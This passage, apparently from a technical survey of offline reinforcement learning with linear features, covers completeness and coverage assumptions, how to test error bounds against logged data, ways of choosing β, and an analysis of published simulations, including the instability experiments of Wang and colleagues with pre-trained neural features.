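| Foster and colleagues | Q^π for every π | all density ratios ≤ 16, discounted | at least S^{1/3} |
| Liu and colleagues | Q*, with a complete class | covers the best policy | at least min{√S, 1/Δ²}/ε |
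| Tkachuk and colleagues, learning | Q^π for every π | whole episodes, all density ratios ≤ C₀ | C₀³H⁷d³/ε² suffice |
| Tkachuk and colleagues, evaluation | Q^π for every π | the same, and a known behaviour policy | C₀⁵H⁷d³/ε² suffice |

### Assumptions to verify before using a polynomial bound

1. Identify the functions that the theorem requires to be linear. "Realizability" can refer to Q*, to the target policy's Q-function or to the Q-functions of all policies, and none of these implies completeness.
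2. If the theorem assumes completeness, look for a reason in the process itself. One-hot features satisfy it. So do groups of state-action pairs that share the same mean reward and the same next-state probabilities. Features that a network learned by predicting returns have no reason to satisfy it, however well they predict. For evaluation, check that the target policy's expected next feature vector is linear in the current one.
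3. Compute the shift constants C_h and their product from the recorded features and next states. If the product is close to 1, fitted Q-evaluation is safe with only a linear Q-function for the target policy.
4. Compute the length of ν̂_h at every step. If it is well above 1, then completeness fails or the data is too thin to estimate the transitions. A length below 1 is not evidence of completeness.
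5. In a discounted problem, compute the eigenvalues of γM and the smallest singular value of I − γM. An eigenvalue of γM near 1 means that small errors in the averages change the answer a great deal.
6. Check whether the theorem measures coverage by features or by density ratios, and for which policies. A large κ says nothing about states that the data lacks.
7. For a theorem about whole episodes, confirm that the dataset keeps the transitions of each episode together and in order. For evaluation, it must also include the behaviour policy's action probabilities.
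8. Put the actual d, H and C₀ into the bound. A polynomial such as C₀³H⁷d³ can exceed any available dataset at a horizon of 10.

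## Testing a bound against data

An analyst can compute nearly everything in the error bounds from a logged dataset, except quantities that depend on the best policy or on state-action pairs missing from the data.

### A procedure for a logged dataset

1. Divide the episodes into a fitting set and a held-out set, keeping each episode whole. Divide all feature vectors by the length of the longest one. Scaling each vector separately to length 1 would change which functions are linear.
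2. Work backwards from step H and compute Λ_h and ŵ_h at each step. Solve the equations with a Cholesky factorisation of Λ_h instead of an explicit inverse, and use double precision. With a million episodes and λ = 1, the condition number of Λ_h can reach a million, which leaves about one correct digit in single precision.
3. Plot the eigenvalues of Λ_h − λI for every step on a logarithmic scale. Where an eigenvalue is below λ, the ridge penalty outweighs the data. As a check on the code, the squared elliptical norms of the recorded pairs must average d_eff/K.
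4. In each recorded state, compare the elliptical norm of the learned policy's action with that of the recorded action. Then estimate the norms along the policy's own path, as described in the section on coverage.
5. Choose β and compute B = 2β·Σ_h E_π̂[‖φ‖_{Λ_h⁻¹}].
6. Compare B with H, and also with H minus the average recorded return. Copying the behaviour policy never loses more than this second number, so a bound on the suboptimality above it has little practical use.

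B limits how far the pessimistic estimate V̂₁ can lie below the true value of the learned policy π̂. It does not limit the suboptimality of π̂, because the suboptimality bound contains the norms along the path of the best policy.

### What the log cannot show

Computing the best policy's features requires knowing the best policy. In a linear MDP, we can bound the suboptimality without them by running the algorithm a second time, adding the penalty instead of subtracting it. If β is valid for both runs, the second run's V̂₁ is at least the optimal value, so the difference between the two runs' values of V̂₁ bounds the suboptimality. Steier calls such data-dependent bounds policy certificates and recommends deploying a policy only when its certificate is below a chosen tolerance. The certificate accounts for every policy, including those the data barely covers, so it is often close to the trivial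 value. In the running example with average rewards of 0.6 and 0.8, the optimistic value is 1 and the pessimistic value is 0.25, which gives a certificate of 0.75.

Data also cannot confirm completeness, but they can refute it. Steier suggests fitting value functions by ridge regression and checking whether the Bellman residuals, r + V̂(s′) − φᵀŵ, grow with the horizon on held-out data. This growth alone is weak evidence against completeness, because the spread of the next value also grows with the number of remaining steps in an exact linear MDP. A sharper test is to predict the held-out residuals from other functions of the state and action, such as products of features. If they can be predicted, the backup of V̂ is not linear in φ.

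Passing the test does not show that completeness holds in states missing from the data. In the hard instance of Wang, Foster and Kakade, the recorded state-action pairs have one-hot features, so every function on those pairs is linear in the features. The residuals therefore show no misfit, because completeness fails only in the unseen state.

### Simulations on synthetic linear MDPs

Simulations avoid both problems because the experimenter knows the true process. Yin and colleagues adapted a test problem from Min and colleagues to compare their variance-weighted algorithm VAPVI with PEVI. The adapted problem has two states and 100 actions. Their paper gives d = 100, but the feature vectors have ten entries. Eight encode the action in binary, and the other two are z and 1 − z, where z = 1 if the agent takes action 0 in state 0 or any action except 0 in state 1, and z = 0 otherwise. The mean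 reward is 0.9 for z = 1 and 0.1 for z = 0.

The experiment compared VAPVI with PEVI over 50 trials at each horizon H (20, 30 and 50), using datasets of 5 to 1,000 episodes. VAPVI's policies came closer to optimal than PEVI's, and its advantage grew with H. With enough episodes, VAPVI also beat the versions of both algorithms without penalties, which performed about as well as each other.

The simulation's design explains much of this. The value of z determines the next state, so the next value has no variance. The algorithm raises variance estimates below 1 to 1, which makes all weights equal apart from estimation errors. VAPVI is then PEVI with a smaller penalty, so the simulation tests the size of the penalty but not the weighting.

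PEVI's penalty is much larger than the main term of VAPVI's. With constants of 1, PEVI's radius is dH = 200 at H = 20. At 1,000 episodes the elliptical norm ‖φ‖ of the best-covered good action is about 0.05, so PEVI's penalty is about 10. The reward at the last step is 0.9, so PEVI would truncate every estimate to zero. The main term of VAPVI's penalty, √d·‖φ‖, is about 0.16. However, VAPVI as printed also subtracts 2H³√d/K, which is about 51 here and would set every estimate to zero, so the simulation must have used a smaller term.

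The theorem for VAPVI does not apply to these runs. One of its four sample-size thresholds is 96²·H¹²·d/κ⁵ times a logarithm, which is more than 10²⁵ episodes at H = 20 and d = 10, even with the best possible κ = 1/d. The actual κ is zero, because numbers up to 99 need only seven binary digits and the eighth entry is always 0. The missing coverage is harmless, since no policy uses that direction.

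Yin and colleagues also used λ = 0.01 instead of the theoretical λ = 1, which regularised too strongly. The effect compounds over an episode because, with one-hot features and n samples per feature, each regression multiplies the estimate by n/(n + λ). For n = 50, H = 50 and λ = 1, the value estimate at the first step includes only about 37% of the last reward.

Nguyen-Tang and colleagues tested their algorithm with the faster 1/K rate on almost the same process, with mean rewards of 0.99 and 0.01. They used horizons of 20, 30, 50 and 80, up to 1,000 episodes, and six values of β between 0 and 2, with 30 runs each. β = 1 was best at every horizon. The loss fell quickly during the first 100 episodes and later reached exactly zero.

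This is expected because the problem is easy. The agent can choose z = 1 in either state, so both states have the same optimal value and the choice of action does not affect the future. An episode is H separate one-step choices, each with a gap of 0.98 between good and bad actions. The theorem behind the experiment bounds the loss by a term of order d³H⁵κ*³/(ΔK), where Δ is the gap and 1/κ* is the smallest probability of any recorded pair. Since the behaviour policy visits 102 pairs, κ* is at least 102. At H = 20 the bound falls below the trivial value only after about 10¹⁴ episodes. The runs show that the loss can fall much faster than 1/√K, but they do not test the powers of d and H in the theorem.

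A simulation in *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* varied coverage, measured by the smallest eigenvalue of the design matrix. Offline data helped a later online learner more when this eigenvalue was larger and when the offline and online environments were more alike. The data stayed useful if the difference between the environments grew in proportion to the eigenvalue, but the benefit faded quickly if the difference grew faster.

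### Choosing β

The simulations show how far a useful β can be from the values for which the bound is proven. The table uses d = 10, H = 20, K = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, and omits the λ term.

| Source of β | Value |
|---|---|
| PEVI, with the smallest constant its proof allows (22) | 17,500 |
| Formula of Nguyen-Tang and colleagues with constant 1, dH·log(dHK/δ) | 3,040 |
| Chi-squared ellipsoid, noise standard deviation H/2 | 52 |
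| Chi-squared ellipsoid, noise standard deviation 0.1 | 0.52 |
| Best value in the simulation | 1 |

The chi-squared radius is σ times the square root of the 1 − δ/H quantile of the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. It assumes Gaussian noise, a fixed behaviour policy and a V̂_{h+1} computed from other episodes. For the simulation, σ = 0.1 is right if the rewards are Bernoulli with means 0.99 and 0.01. In other problems, an analyst can estimate σ from the held-out residuals. The resulting β is approximate, and is too small if the residuals are larger in poorly covered regions.

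Most people instead try several values of β and keep the one whose policy performs best. The theorem then no longer applies, because it assumes β was chosen in advance. If they measure performance by running the policies in the real environment, the method is also no longer offline.

Held-out data restores part of the guarantee. An analyst can learn one policy for each of m values of β on half of the episodes, then use the other half to compute a confidence interval for each policy's value, with δ/m in place of δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy with the highest lower limit has a value at least that high. For six candidates, the correction widens a Hoeffding-type interval by about 22%, and evaluating on half of the data widens it by another 41%. The behaviour policy should be among the candidates, because its value can be estimated from its average return without any assumption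 about the features. The interval for any other policy is valid only if the evaluation method's assumptions hold, and none of the intervals shows how much better the optimal policy would be.

### Measuring an exponent from a log-log slope

If the loss behaves like c·K^{−b}, its logarithm is a straight line in log K with slope −b. One can estimate b in a simulator by averaging the loss over many independent datasets at each of several values of K, each double the last, and fitting a line to the logarithms. The loss halves when K grows fourfold under a 1/√K rate, and when K doubles under a 1/K rate.

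The exponent of d can be tested the same way. When d rises from 10 to 40, a loss proportional to d grows fourfold and one proportional to d^{3/2} grows eightfold. K, H, the noise and the density ratio must stay constant while d changes, and K must exceed the burn-in for the largest d. The simulations by Yin and colleagues and by Nguyen-Tang and colleagues vary only K, H and β, so they provide no evidence about this exponent.

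If the loss at each end of the range has a standard error of 10%, the slope on a log-log plot has a standard error of 0.06 over a tenfold range but 0.20 over a twofold range, which is barely precise enough to distinguish d from d^{3/2}. Logarithmic factors also change the slope, so a loss of exactly √(log K/K) has a slope of −0.42 between 100 and 10,000 episodes, rather than the −0.5 of 1/√K.

When the data covers a direction, that direction's elliptical norm shrinks like 1/√K by construction, whatever the policy does, so the slope of a bound is not evidence about the slope of the loss.

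Even an accurately measured slope may differ from the theorem's rate. Suppose the data contain K/2 reward samples for each of two actions, the noise has standard deviation ½, and the mean rewards differ by Δ. The greedy rule picks the worse action with probability about Φ(−Δ√K), where Φ is the normal distribution function. The table gives the rule's expected loss, ΔΦ(−Δ√K).

| K | Δ = 0.01 | Δ = 0.1 | Worst Δ for this K |
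|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0046 | 0.0159 | 0.0170 |
| 400 | 0.0042 | 0.0023 | 0.0085 |
| 1,600 | 0.0034 | 0.000003 | 0.0042 |

As K grows, the loss hardly changes with Δ = 0.01 and falls sharply with Δ = 0.1. Only the last column has a slope of −½, because its gap shrinks as K grows. A minimax theorem is about that column, because it guarantees that for every K, some process is this hard. An experiment on a fixed process therefore cannot refute the theorem by finding a steeper slope. It could refute an upper bound by finding a loss above the bound when the assumptions hold.

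### Pre-trained neural features under distribution shift

The simulations so far all used processes designed to be linear. *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation* (Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues, 2021) tests whether errors multiply in practice, as they do in the hard instance, using features for which nobody can prove completeness.

Wang and colleagues ran experiments on six standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a car up a hill, and controlling four simulated walking robots. For each task, they first trained a policy online with a deep reinforcement learning method. They used the final policy as the target policy and the last hidden layer of its value network as the features. Since the network's output is linear in this layer, the features should represent the target policy's Q-function well, at least in the states seen in training.

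They then recorded a million transitions from the target policy and added either 0.5, 1 or 2 million transitions from random actions, or a million transitions from one of four weaker policies. They ran fitted Q-evaluation, which they call fitted Q-iteration, and LSTD. They repeated the whole process five times, including training the network, and measured the error on 100 randomly chosen states.

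The setup favoured both methods. At least a third of the data came from the target policy, so no density ratio against the data exceeds 3. Wang and colleagues also tried five values of λ between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹ and reported the one with the smallest true error, which an analyst with only logged data cannot do. (They divide the covariance matrix by the sample size. For an unnormalised Λ and two million samples, these values correspond to 0.02 and 200,000.)

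The table gives the root-mean-square error of LSTD on two of the robots. The average true values were 321 for Hopper and 337 for Walker2d.

| Random transitions added | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 13.9 |
| 0.5 million | 9.4 | 32.7 |
| 1 million | 13.2 | 45.6 |
| 2 million | 16.9 | 67.8 |

The error grew about eightfold on Hopper and fivefold on Walker2d, even though the experimenters only added data. Under Bellman completeness this should not happen, because extra data can only enlarge Λ and so cannot raise the elliptical norm of a given feature vector. The results are strong evidence that either these features are not complete or the Q-function is not linear on the states that the random actions reached. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

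Adding random trajectories changes which values the regression uses. In the target policy's own data, the state-action pair that follows a recorded pair usually resembles other recorded pairs. Random trajectories reach states that the target policy seldom visits, and their regression responses depend on the value of the action the target policy would take there. Neither source recorded that action in those states, so the regression must extrapolate its value.

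For discounted problems, Wang and colleagues prove that fitted Q-evaluation needs only a linear Q-function if the shift constant from the previous section is below 1/γ², which is about 1.02 at γ = 0.99.

Data from weaker policies caused larger failures. With fitted Q-evaluation, the error grew exponentially with the number of rounds in some runs. Wang and colleagues compared the final error with the difference in value between the target policy and the weaker one, because an estimate whose error exceeds that difference cannot reliably be used to choose the better policy. The error exceeded the difference in 19 of 24 cases, and in nine it was above 1,000. Four of the other five cases were on HalfCheetah, where the differences ranged from 118 to 483. On Hopper, two of the supposedly weaker policies were slightly better than the target.

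Random Fourier features, which are randomly chosen cosine functions of the input, also gave worse results as the amount of random data increased, so the problem is not specific to neural networks. The choice of λ made a large difference whenever the dataset included random trajectories.

The additional simulation by Wang and colleagues, which uses Gaussian features, is less convincing. It has d = 100, γ = 0.99, an exactly linear Q-function and no noise, yet the error of fitted Q-evaluation grows exponentially with 100 samples and more slowly with 200. They describe the coverage as sufficient in both cases. That is true with 200 samples, where the smallest eigenvalue of the normalised covariance is about 0.09, but not with 100, where it is only of order 10⁻⁴. The next features are independent of the current ones, so the matrix that multiplies the error shrinks towards zero as the number of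 samples N grows. Its largest eigenvalue is about √(d/(N − d − 1)), which is 1.0 at N = 200 and 0.5 at N = 500. The growth would therefore disappear with a few hundred more samples, unlike in the hard instance.

Later theory has mostly explained these failures. The eigenvalue condition of Perdomo and colleagues accounts for the exponential growth. The reweighted form of fitted Q-evaluation, mentioned in the section on evaluating a fixed policy, suits this experiment well because ideal weights would be at most 3 and would recover the target policy's data. Wang and colleagues note that importance sampling would succeed for the same reason, which holds only because so much of the data came from the target policy. In 2025, Steier still warned against applying linear-MDP bounds to arbitrary deep-network features.

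Wang and colleagues also criticise common benchmarks whose datasets come from training runs of online algorithms. Such data can contain many episodes close to the target policy, so good results on it may not carry over to more varied logs.

An analyst whose log mixes several known policies can run a similar test by evaluating one of them with fitted Q-evaluation on the whole log and comparing the result with the average return of that policy's own episodes. The analyst then repeats the test with fewer of those episodes. A large discrepancy shows that the features are unsuitable for this log, while agreement is evidence only about policies similar to the recorded ones.

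### Signs of failure

- The bound is vacuous. If B exceeds H, or if the truncation sets most estimates to zero, the penalty has erased the differences between actions and the learned policy is arbitrary. Count the recorded states in which every action has a value of zero.
- An eigenvalue of Λ_h − λI is near zero. Project the learned policy's features onto its eigenvector. If the projection is zero for every available action, as for the unused binary digit in the simulation, the direction is harmless. Otherwise the estimate there depends on λ and not on data. Yin and colleagues suggest learning only in the covered directions, at the cost of a constant loss if the best policy needs the others.
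- Estimates grow as the regression moves back through the steps. Plot the logarithm of the largest |φᵀŵ_h| against h before any truncation. True values grow at most linearly, up to H − h + 1, so a straight line on this plot that rises above that limit means that errors are multiplying. Truncation hides the problem by keeping every estimate in range, so count how often it applies.
- The answer depends strongly on λ. If changing λ by a factor of ten moves the estimate by more than its error bar, the data does not determine the value.
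- Extra data makes the estimates worse. Refit without each source of data in turn. If removing random or low-quality episodes shifts a policy's value far beyond the error bars, the linear model does not fit all sources at once.
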